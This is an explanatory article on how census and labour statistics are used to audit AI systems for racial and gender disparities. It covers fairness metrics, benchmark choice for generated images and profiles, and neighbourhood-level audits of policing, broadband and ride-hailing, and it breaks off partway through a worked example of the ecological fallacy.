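# Using census data to audit AI systems for group disparities

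## What a census records and what a fairness audit needs

A fairness audit of an AI system measures how the system's decisions or outputs differ between groups of people. The system might score loan applicants, rank job candidates or select patients for extra care. The groups are usually defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race, ethnicity or sex. To compare approval rates for Black and white applicants, an auditor needs to know each applicant's race and the system's decision. The company running the system has the decisions in its logs, but very often has no record of which group each person belongs to.

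A census is an official count of a country's population that also records some characteristics of each person, including race or ethnicity in many countries. It does not record who applied for a loan or how software evaluated the application. An auditor who uses census data therefore has to combine it with separate records of the AI system's outputs, and usually cannot match the two person by person.

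### Counts, samples and registers

Every ten years the U.S. Census Bureau tries to count everyone in the country, using a short set of questions about age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and whether the household owns or rents its home. It collects data on education, employment, internet access and transport through the American Community Survey (ACS), which runs every month and goes to a sample of about 3.5 million addresses, according to the Bureau's *The Importance of the American Community Survey and the Decennial Census*. The Bureau pools the answers over one or five years, so an ACS figure describes a period rather than a single date, and because it comes from a sample, it carries sampling error. According to NC State University Libraries' *Detailed Comparison of Decennial and ACS data*, the sample is too small to give accurate figures for a census block, the smallest unit of census geography.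 An auditor therefore needs the ten-year count to find the racial make-up of a few streets, and has to accept a larger area for data on jobs or schooling.

The Netherlands sends out no census questionnaire. It held its last traditional census in 1971, and *The Dutch Virtual Census 2001* (Linder, 2004) reports that privacy worries afterwards made people less willing to take part. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, now assembles the census from files that the state already keeps. For 2021, according to *Transition to a register-based census* (Schulte Nordholt, 2023), these included the population register, files on employees and the self-employed, tax and social security records and a housing register. No register covers occupation, so the office used its labour survey, which reaches around one percent of workers, and weighted the answers to represent everyone (Stolk, *2021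 Census provides an accurate picture of our population*).

This kind of census is cheap and quick, but it can contain only what an authority or survey has already recorded. The Dutch sources include date of birth, marital status and country of birth. None of the registers on Schulte Nordholt's list records self-identified race or ethnicity, so an audit method based on the American race question has no direct Dutch equivalent.

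The Dutch approach is spreading. *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (United Nations Statistics Division, 2025) reports that 69% of responding countries still contacted every household in the 2020 round of censuses, while 12% used registers alone. In Europe, 38% used registers alone. The worldwide register-only share was 5% in the 2010 round, and *The Evolving Census Landscape* (Tadesse, 2025) reports that 23% of countries plan to use registers alone in the 2030 round.

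### What actually reaches the auditor

Hardly any auditors see a completed census form. The most familiar census product is the summary table, which gives the number of people in an area who belong to each group, such as Hispanic residents or renters. Tables from the American Community Survey (ACS) go down to census tracts, which have a few thousand people each, and to the block groups within them.

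In April 2026 the Census Bureau also published tables of names from the 2020 Census. They cover every name that occurred 100 times or more, which comes to 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names (U.S. Census Bureau, *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The tables break down each name by race and Hispanic origin. For example, 91% of people with the last name Garcia described themselves as Hispanic. The counts are national, and the tables do not pair first names with last names (U.S. Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026), so an auditor cannot look up Maria Garcia of Phoenix. To use her surname and neighbourhood together, the auditor has to combine them by calculation, as in the widely used method Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

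A third product consists of individual records with identifying details removed. The Bureau's public file of this type holds about two-thirds of the ACS responses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021). Each row is one person or one housing unit, so a researcher can cross any characteristic with any other instead of relying on the Bureau's published tables. But the smallest area in the file has about 100,000 residents, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *What are the Public Use Microdata Areas (PUMAs)* explains, and nobody can look up a particular loan applicant in the file.

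The full records stay inside the statistics office. American law allows the Census Bureau to use them only to produce statistics. Statistics Netherlands lets researchers work with linked records on its own secure platform, and one team used it to join the national COVID-19 vaccination registry to the population register through a personal identifier. Of all these forms of census data, only the restricted records can link a decision about a person to that person's official characteristics.

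### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of an outcome or an error. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, set out the common measures in a compact notation. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, and Y = 1 for the outcome that would justify it, here that the applicant would repay. A is the applicant's group, with a for the group generally at an advantage and b for the other. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) then means the share of group a that gets a favourable decision, also known as its selection rate. Two of the measures are differences:

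Difference in selection rates = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Difference in true positive rates = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

The second formula is the first one restricted to people who would repay. Auditors also divide one selection rate by the other:

Ratio of selection rates = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Suppose a lender's model has handled 1,500 applications, with these invented results:

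| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 300 |
| Approved | 600 | 225 |
| Approved and would repay | 560 | 195 |
| Selection rate | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 225 / 500 = 45% |
| True positive rate | 560 / 800 = 70% | 195 / 300 = 65% |

The difference in selection rates is 15 percentage points, the difference in true positive rates is 5 points, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.75. The difference in selection rates is much larger than the difference in true positive rates because a smaller share of group b would repay (60% against 80%). If the model approved group b at the same rates as group a, 70% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, it would approve 210 + 40 = 250 of the 500, or 50%. So 10 of the 15 points come from the different mix of applicants, and the other 5 come from the model treating applicants with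 the same repayment prospects differently.

Kallus and colleagues note that the true positive rate is often considered the more relevant measure where a decision should follow qualifications. But a real auditor could not fill in the second row of the table, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Repayment may also reflect earlier unequal treatment, for instance if group b has been paying higher interest. A census can help with A but has no information on repayment, Y, which is one reason why audits that rely on census data so often report selection rates.

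A ratio means little without the underlying rates. Approval rates of 4% and 3% also give 0.75, although they differ by only one percentage point. If the auditor counts refusals instead, the same two groups have rates of 96% and 97%, and the ratio is about 0.99.

### From a disparity to a finding of discrimination

The 15-point gap in the example could have different causes. The lender might have deliberately marked group b down. It might be using a criterion that does little to predict repayment but that group b fails more often. Or applicants in the two groups might differ in income and existing debts, which a lender may legitimately consider.

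American law has two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment, as Kallus and colleagues informally define it, is intentionally treating someone differently because of membership in a protected class. Disparate impact is harming one class more than another, even through a policy that looks neutral. A difference in rates alone does not prove a claim under either theory. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes disparate-impact liability as covering practices that have discriminatory effects and lack a legitimate business justification. An audit can measure the effect, but judging the justification requires examining the business and the alternatives it had. A lender whose overall approval rates are equal across groups may still have rejected a qualified applicant because of race.

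In the United States, the legal weight of a disparity now depends on which law applies. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule, effective July 21, that removed disparate impact from the federal regulation on credit discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule. Creditors still had reason to keep measuring disparities, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), because disparate-impact liability remained under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

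### Why the protected attribute is missing

In American consumer lending the gap is deliberate. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, provides that a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024) lists some exceptions, such as a lender's test of its own compliance. The rule is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate on purpose, but a lender that does not know an applicant's race will also find it harder to notice unintentional discrimination.

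Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act provides for collecting race and ethnicity from applicants. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, neither the lender's compliance staff nor the regulator has this data. The 2026 amendments did not change that, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists limits on collecting protected information among its topics. Small-business lending is due to become another exception, with a CFPB compliance date of January 1, 2028.

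According to Kallus and colleagues, health plans face no equivalent ban, yet they lacked race and ethnicity data for most of their members. Collecting the data costs money, and some people don't disclose their race because they fear discrimination. Their account relies on research from 2011, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

In the technology industry, caution has been as much an obstacle as law. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them at for-profit technology companies. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had data on age and gender. Outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service, few practitioners had data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one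 of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Outside consultants, and firms that sell software to other businesses, had even less demographic data.

Much of that caution came from Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives special protection to data on race but not to data on age or gender. Few of the people whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought the law forbade collection outright, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. The interviews are more than five years old and 80% of the participants worked in the United States, so they are weak evidence about European companies today. Still, the only attempts to collect racial data outside the United States that participants mentioned were in hiring. A European auditor can thus be worse off than an American one, because the United States census at least records race when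 a lender does not, while in a country like the Netherlands both the census and the lender may lack that data.

### Why a model that never sees race can still produce a disparity

A model can produce disparities between groups even when its data has no column recording group membership, because other inputs carry much of the same information. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) gives the example of American ZIP codes, which correlate with race because of practices like redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods based on who lived there.

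A model can approve two groups at different rates even if it has no information on anyone's group. Suppose two districts have 1,000 applicants each. In North, 800 applicants belong to group a and 200 to group b; in South, the numbers are reversed. The model approves 70% of applicants from North and 40% from South, and everyone within a district has the same chance of approval. Group a then gets 560 + 80 = 640 approvals, a rate of 64%, and group b gets 140 + 320 = 460, a rate of 46%. The 18-point gap equals the difference in the share of each group living in North (80% against 20%) multiplied by the difference in approval rates between the districts (70% against 40%), or 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Deleting race from the model's inputs can't reduce this gap, because race was never one of them. Deleting the district might help, unless income or the name of a school carries the same signal.

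The correlation between address and race that allows the disparity also helps an auditor study it. With census data, an auditor can compare a system's outputs with population shares, for instance by comparing the doctors in an image generator's pictures with the people who practise medicine. An auditor can also describe the neighbourhoods where favourable decisions are common and those where they are rare, without assigning a race to anybody, or use names and addresses together to infer each person's probable group. A statistics office can link a file of decisions to its own records and return only the rates for each group. Researchers can also test fairness methods on the anonymised individual records.

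## Population shares as a yardstick for an AI system's output

The simplest way to use official statistics in an audit is to compare two percentages. The auditor divides a group's share of the system's output, such as the share of women in 1,000 generated pictures of doctors, by the group's share of a benchmark population. A result below 1 means that the group appears less often in the output than in that population. Published tables are enough for the benchmark, so the auditor doesn't have to link individual records. The auditor still needs to know which groups appear in the output. This is fairly easy with invented people, because a generated profile may state a gender, and human coders or software can judge a picture. With a shortlist of real applicants, the auditor again faces the problem of missing group data.

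Most of the difficulty, and a good deal of the disagreement between audits, comes from choosing the population to divide by.

### Residents, eligible people, applicants and workers

Suppose a group makes up 30% of a city's residents, 15% of the qualified applicants for a job, and 18% of an algorithm's shortlist. The shortlist underrepresents the group relative to residents (18 / 30 = 0.6) but overrepresents it relative to qualified applicants (18 / 15 = 1.2).

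The two results are consistent because 0.6 = 0.5 × 1.2, where 0.5 is the group's share of qualified applicants divided by its share of residents (15 / 30). The whole shortfall arose before the algorithm ranked anybody, and the ranking offset a little of it. The comparison with residents can show that few of the city's good jobs are likely to go to the group, which a city council might want to know, but it can't show that the algorithm is the cause. Unequal schooling, a difference in age between the groups or the employer's choice of where to advertise could all have produced the 0.5.

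Comparing the shortlist with qualified applicants is a better test of the algorithm, but someone has to decide who counts as qualified. If the employer demands a degree that the job doesn't need, and fewer people in the group have one, the comparison leaves out the people harmed by that requirement. A ratio of 1.2 doesn't prove fair treatment either, because the group's applicants may be stronger on average, and an even-handed ranking might then have given them 25% of the places. On a shortlist of 100, chance alone would typically move the count by three or four names, so it could easily explain 18 places instead of the expected 15, but is unlikely to explain 18 instead of 30.

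The 1.2 also differs slightly from the ratio of selection rates because the benchmark includes the group itself. With 1,000 qualified applicants and 100 places, 18 of the group's 150 applicants succeed (12%), compared with 82 of the other 850 (9.6%), so the ratio of selection rates is about 1.24.

People eligible for a job, such as adults with a nursing degree, are a narrower group than residents but a broader one than applicants. The American Community Survey can provide rough estimates of each demographic group's share of eligible people. Comparing that with the group's share of applicants, which only the employer's records can provide, shows whether its eligible members are applying less often than others.

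Another possible benchmark is the demographic makeup of the people who already do the job. In the United States, these figures usually come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which takes them from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for it. Audits of generated pictures and text usually use this benchmark because there is no pool of applicants to compare the output with. It is a poor benchmark for hiring, because if employers have turned a group away for decades, an algorithm that continues to do so will match it. Any of these benchmarks can also be inaccurate. If the official count misses part of a group, the group will look better represented in the system's output than it is.

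### Women's ages online and in generated résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested whether online media and language models present women as younger than men, and whether the real workforce could explain it. They analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models. The largest set contained 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour". Three people judged the gender and age of each face, and women were judged to be younger than men. Among celebrities with publicly known birth dates, the women pictured on the film site IMDb were also younger than the men, by 6.5 years on average.

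The comparison with official figures was much coarser. No official American table gives age and gender together for each occupation, so the researchers matched 867 of their categories to occupations and grouped these into five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every year of official data they examined, but Google Images showed men as older. They found the same reversal in production and services. This is good evidence that the images do not simply reflect the workforce, but it can't show whether that is true for any single occupation. The image searches date from August 2020.

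In June 2024 the team also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. The résumés made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women. This part of the study needs no benchmark population, because the names differed only in gender and were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Official figures help test whether the age gap in the résumés reflects the workforce, and Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference in age between working women and men.

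### Generated workers and labour statistics

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, a study presented at a fairness conference in June 2026, compared generated people with official figures occupation by occupation. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for a profile of an American worker in each of 41 occupations. They repeated each request 10,000 times (1,000 for DeepSeek), always in a fresh conversation so that a model could not balance one answer against another, and compared the results with BLS figures for 2023.

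A 2015 audit of Google Image Search by Kay, Matuszek and Munson separated two kinds of distortion. A group may appear too often or too rarely across occupations, or the output may exaggerate existing differences, so that a mostly male job looks almost entirely male.

The models hardly varied workers' gender within an occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers, and Gemini for 89%. A gap in percentage points can hide this lack of variation. If 87% of real nurses are women and a model produces only women, the gap is just 13 points even though the output includes no men.

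The majority gender in the output was not always the stereotypical one. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, it was the minority in the BLS figures, and in 20 of these 27 it was women. Women are 23% of chefs in the BLS data but were 59% to 100% of the generated chefs. They were also 85% of the software developers Gemini generated, against a real share of 20%. Whether women were over- or underrepresented overall is less clear. The simple average across occupations puts them slightly above their real share, while the pooled regression puts them 6.1 points below it in a typical occupation, so the results for individual jobs are more reliable than any single total.

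The gaps were larger for race. White workers appeared 31 percentage points less often than in the BLS figures and Black workers 9 points less often, while Hispanic workers appeared 17 points more often and Asian workers 12 points more often. Part of the white shortfall comes from how workers are counted. BLS counts a worker who is white and Hispanic in both groups, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their profiles more than one label, so nearly every profile labelled Hispanic lowers the white share. This explains much less of the Black shortfall, which is also larger relative to the group's size. Some stereotypes held for nearly every profile of an occupation. For example, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

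Later stages of training may explain some of the tilt towards women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage. They asked the copies for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model, which would turn an even split into about 76% women. Women appeared more often than in the 2025 BLS figures in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The fine-tuning text had only 7.7% more female than male words, which is too few to account for the change, so the cause is still unknown. The study covered only one small model, and its choice of occupations may have favoured those where the model already leaned female.

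### Generated pictures

Image generators have more often overrepresented men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures with four older versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. Half of the 20 occupations were traditionally associated with women, but 76% of the pictures showed men. Women are 92% of hair stylists in the 2023 BLS data but were 31% of hair stylists in the pictures from one version, SDXL. Averaged over all occupations, women's share of the pictures was below their share in the BLS data by 20 percentage points (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) to 31 points (SDXL).

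Job titles can be too vague to have one benchmark. About 29% of janitors and building cleaners are women, but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners are. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46% for "cleaner". The generators showed women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners, so the shortfall is 26 to 38 percentage points against the combined figure, 9 to 21 against janitors and 69 to 81 against maids. Women are underrepresented whichever figure the auditor picks, but the size of the gap varies so much with that choice that it is close to meaningless.

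Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *BAFIS*, finding no sign that the five generators they tested, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, exaggerated the gender differences in the German labour market. They prompted the generators in English and German and compared the results with figures from the German Federal Employment Agency. The two studies are hard to compare because the German comparison used broad sectors, which match its 151 occupations only approximately, and errors in different jobs can cancel out within a sector.

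*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* has a good example of opposite errors partly cancelling in an overall figure. Google's image generator Imagen showed men in 50% of its pictures of American hospital executives, against 60% in reality, a modest gap. But men were 53% of its chief medical officers, against 86% in reality, and 38% of its chief nursing officers, against 9%.

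Even a precisely defined profession can have more than one reasonable benchmark. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared generated pictures of critical-care doctors with both attending physicians, who have finished their training, and trainees:

| Share of women | Adult critical care | Paediatric critical care |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Trainees | 34.7% | 65.2% |
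| DALL-E 3 pictures | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Midjourney 6.0 pictures | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 pictures | 19.7% | 60.3% |

Stable Diffusion's images of paediatric doctors include too many women if the benchmark is attending physicians and too few if it is trainees. DALL-E 3 shows too many women by either benchmark, and Midjourney shows too few.

Some prompts do not specify an occupation. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 pictures with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 from phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Over 96% of the people in the pictures were white. Neither the United States nor the world has a population close to 96% white, so white people are overrepresented whichever one an auditor uses for comparison. Gemini's pictures skewed towards women and GPT's towards men.

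### The argument that outputs should match the population

None of these gaps is a fault unless the output ought to have matched the benchmark. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, point out that researchers rarely justify the standard they use. The case for matching might run like this:

1. When a request leaves gender or race open, the outputs still have some group make-up over many requests.
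2. That make-up influences what people believe about who does a job.
3. A system should not give people false beliefs about the world.
4. Official statistics are the best evidence of who does the job.
5. So the group make-up of the outputs should match official statistics.

Balestrio's pictures of "a person" support the opening premise, but the evidence that such pictures influence people is weaker. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples, and then estimate the average age of people in various jobs. Those who searched for unrelated things guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in jobs they associated with women than in jobs they associated with men. Among those who found pictures of workers, the gap between jobs illustrated with a woman and jobs illustrated with a man was 0.84 years wider. The effect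 is real but small, and it was measured immediately after the search, with search results instead of generated pictures.

Many users seem to want generated pictures to match the population shares they believe are true, though those beliefs are often wrong. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in groups such as nurses, firefighters and CEOs. Each person then chose the most appropriate of 11 generated pictures of ten people, which ranged from no women to ten. The average choice was close to the average estimate in every category. Participants thought 24% of nurses were men, while the BLS figure that Gupta and Brown used implies 13%. A generator that followed the official statistics would therefore show fewer male nurses than these users think there are.

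The argument leaves several questions open when a user asks for "a nurse." A single picture can't be 87% female, so the conclusion can only apply to many pictures together, and it would require the system to show a man about 13% of the time. The prompt also names no country, and the premise about official statistics does not specify whose statistics to use. How much this matters depends on how the pictures or profiles will be used. Someone illustrating a get-well card doesn't need to match the statistics, but a company that generates 1,000 nurses to stand in for survey respondents needs roughly 130 men among them, or its results will be skewed.

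Today's population is the wrong benchmark for a historical scene. Google's Gemini drew public criticism in 2024 for showing people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War. The argument about false beliefs still holds in this case and counts against the pictures, provided that the benchmark is the people who were actually there. The pictures also raised a concern beyond accuracy because, as Richter and colleagues note, the Nazi regime persecuted and killed members of the minorities shown in its uniforms.

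The argument is weakest for an occupation whose make-up reflects past exclusion. About 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies are women. Pictures in that proportion would be accurate, but they might also help keep the share low. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people are less likely to regard a profession as open to them if they do not see others like themselves in it. The premise about false beliefs treats accuracy as decisive, but here accuracy competes with the aim of showing people that a profession is open to them. Both van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues therefore use the BLS figures as a description and not as a target. However, a system that shows 85% of software developers as women may encourage some girls, but it also hides the fact that women are still a small minority in the field.

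### Other standards

The obvious alternative is equal shares for every group. This standard needs no statistics, so it can be used for jobs that have none. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), for example, found no published BLS share for models, florists or cheerleaders. Equal shares also avoid carrying past exclusion forward. They work less well for race, because the target depends on how many categories the auditor uses. Each group should get 25% if there are four and about 17% if there are six, whatever its real size. Equal shares were also unpopular with users. Only 5% of Richter and colleagues' participants chose an even split for a group they believed to be uneven, while 12% wanted the picture to show the real minority as the majority. Another 14% thought the group was mixed but still wanted the picture to show only the more common gender, apparently because they were looking for a typical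 example.

For decisions about real people, a group's share of qualified applicants is a better yardstick than its share of residents. In the shortlist example, raising the group's share from 18% to 30% would mean choosing 30 of its 150 qualified applicants (20%) and 70 of the other 850 (8.2%). Its members would then be about 2.4 times as likely to be shortlisted as other applicants whom the employer also considers qualified. Someone might defend that as a remedy for earlier exclusion, or because the qualifications themselves are unfair, but the census figure alone doesn't justify it.

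Another option is to set no group target and require only that the system treat each person on the merits. An auditor can test this by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the score changes. A system could fail that test even if its shortlist matched every benchmark. The requirement doesn't work for generated people, because they aren't real people who can be treated fairly or unfairly. Leaving out a target also doesn't make the output neutral. None of Balestrio's prompts specified a white person. A developer who sets no target in effect accepts whatever the training produced, unless the system asks users what they want or lets them adjust the output.

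## Auditing by neighbourhood

A company that has no record of its customers' race usually has their addresses. An auditor can use these to find the census area each customer lives in, and then test whether outcomes differ between areas with different racial makeup. The auditor doesn't have to guess anybody's race, but the result describes areas rather than people. Someone who reads it as a result about people can get the size of a disparity wrong, and sometimes its direction.

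### From an address to a comparison

The auditor first converts each address into a latitude and longitude and looks up which census area contains that point, a process called geocoding. The Census Bureau runs an online tool that does this for American addresses. ZIP codes are a poor shortcut because they don't follow census boundaries.

The area's code then links the address to published tables. In the United States, these are usually the American Community Survey (ACS) tables of race and median income for block groups, which have about 600 to 3,000 people each. The tables should cover roughly the same years as the decisions and use the same boundaries as the geocoding tool, since the Census Bureau redraws some areas every ten years.

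Next, the auditor sorts the areas by composition, for example into four groups from the smallest white share to the largest, and calculates the outcome rate in each group. If an internet provider makes slow offers to 30% of addresses in a city's poorest areas and to 5% in its richest, the gap is 25 percentage points. Doing this city by city keeps differences between cities out of the comparison.

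The auditor can then use a regression to estimate how large the gap would be between areas with, say, the same population density and number of competing providers. If the gap falls to one point, those two factors account for nearly all of it, at least statistically.

### Crime predictions and internet offers

PredPol was American software that predicted where crimes would happen so that police could patrol there. Each prediction covered a 500-by-500-foot square during one shift. The company said its algorithm used no data on race and so could not violate civil rights. Reporters from the non-profit newsroom The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo tested this after finding millions of predictions on an unprotected server. They kept 5.9 million, made for 38 city and county police agencies between 2018 and early 2021, and matched each one to its census block group. In each jurisdiction,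 they identified the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and compared their residents to the jurisdiction's whole population.

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole population. White residents did so in only 8. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median block group was at least 26% Black, but the most-targeted ones were at least 51% Black on average. The pattern was weaker for each minority separately, appearing in 25 jurisdictions for Black residents and 21 for Latino residents. The Latino count is not far from what chance would produce. Because ACS figures for block groups have wide margins of error, the reporters repeated the analysis with the lower and upper ends of each estimate. Only the results for Native Americans changed much, and the reporters left those out.

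PredPol's chief executive replied that areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The area comparison can't test that claim, since nobody has a count of all crimes, reported or not. It also can't show what the police did with the predictions, because almost every department refused to release that information. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* quotes a deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, who said he would liken the software to "policing bias-by-proxy." His department had stopped using it.

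Later reporting cast doubt on whether the predictions were useful. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Most were bound to be wrong, since the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day. Plainfield officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The company, by then called Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023. Another police technology firm, SoundThinking, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

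The internet audit had better data on outcomes, because the reporters could look up the provider's offer for each address. For The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), they collected 1.1 million offers from AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink, sampling a tenth of the known addresses in each block group. A provider typically charged the same price for its basic plan throughout a city, but the speed varied. AT&T, for example, charged $55 a month for speeds from 0.768 to 300 megabits per second. The reporters classed speeds below 25 megabits per second as "slow" and counted a gap of at least five percentage points as a disparity.

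| Areas compared | Cities with a disparity | Cities with one after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income and upper-income | 35 of 38 | 26 of 38 |
| Least white and most white | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Worst-rated and best-rated on 1930s lending maps | 22 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered slow internet service to 53% of addresses in lower-income areas and 7% in upper-income ones. The reporters adjusted for population density, the number of competitors and the share of households that already had broadband. The article's introduction says the disparities remained after this adjustment in the "vast majority" of cities, but by the reporters' own threshold, this is not true for race. However, the adjustment may remove too much of the disparity. Fewer households will pay $55 for a very slow connection, so poor service can cause low take-up as well as result from it.

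None of the companies disputed that they charged the same for different speeds. AT&T objected that the analysis ignored its discounts for poor households, and an industry group said old networks can cost more to run than new ones.

In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule against discrimination in broadband access. According to the law firm Lerman Senter, the rule covered both intentional discrimination and policies with unequal effects. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on May 6, 2026, holding that Congress had not given the FCC authority over unintentional discrimination (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule*, 2026). Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity* reports that the FCC had never used its powers against digital discrimination.

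### Ride-hailing fares

Unlike an internet offer, which is tied to an address, a ride-hailing fare also depends on the trip and the time of day. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, used trip records that the city of Chicago requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish. Removing shared rides and incomplete records left about 68 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. The records give the census tracts where each trip began and ended but no information about the passenger.

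The researchers calculated the average fare per mile in each tract and split the tracts at a chosen non-white share, such as 20%. They then subtracted the average fare above the split from the average below it and divided by the standard deviation to get Cohen's d. They repeated this for many splits and took a weighted average. A negative result means that fares were higher where the non-white share was higher. The result was −0.32 for drop-off tracts and −0.22 for pick-up tracts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Fares were also higher in poorer tracts (−0.28 for drop-offs), but the strongest demographic link was with age, with higher fares in tracts that had fewer residents over 40 (0.69).

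Taxi fares over the same months had no clear link with the non-white share, which points towards something specific to ride-hailing, although the taxi records covered fewer tracts (820 against 1,159). Ride-hailing trips that ended in less white tracts also took longer per mile, by almost the same margin as the fares (−0.31), so slow traffic may explain much of the fare difference. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that a shortage of drivers could also have raised prices, but they couldn't test this because the companies don't publish ride requests or where they send drivers. They also warn that a passenger's race can't be inferred from the tract, since people take rides to places where they don't live.

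Later work has not settled the question. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on Chicago's 2023 ride-hailing fares and used it to estimate what taxi passengers would have paid for the same trips. They found insufficient evidence that ride-hailing cost more, but they did not compare neighbourhoods. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) links ACS data to forecasts of ride demand in Chicago's 77 zones. It tests research models on 2019 trips instead of auditing a system in use.

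Prices can also differ between people in the same place, which tract averages would hide. In tests in March and April 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) got eight different prices for ten airport trips on one route in Portland, Oregon, at similar times. Uber replied that two requests made at different moments are not the same trip.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing a conclusion about individuals from a pattern across areas. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two areas:

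| | Group B | Group A | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Area 2 | 20 | 80 | 70 |

The approval rate is 20 percentage points lower in the mostly-B area than in the mostly-A area. But both areas contain both groups, and the table doesn't show how many approvals went to each group. The estimated gap between the groups therefore depends on how the auditor assumes approvals were split within each area.

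One assumption is that everyone within an area has the same chance of approval, whatever their group. The lender then approves half of each group in Area 1 and 70% of each group in Area 2:

B: 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.7 = 54 of 100, or 54%

A: 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.7 = 66 of 100, or 66%

B minus A = −12 points

Goodman's regression, named after the statistician Leo Goodman, assumes instead that each group has the same approval rate in every area. Writing b and a for those two rates, the areas give two equations:

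0.8b + 0.2a = 0.5

0.2b + 0.8a = 0.7

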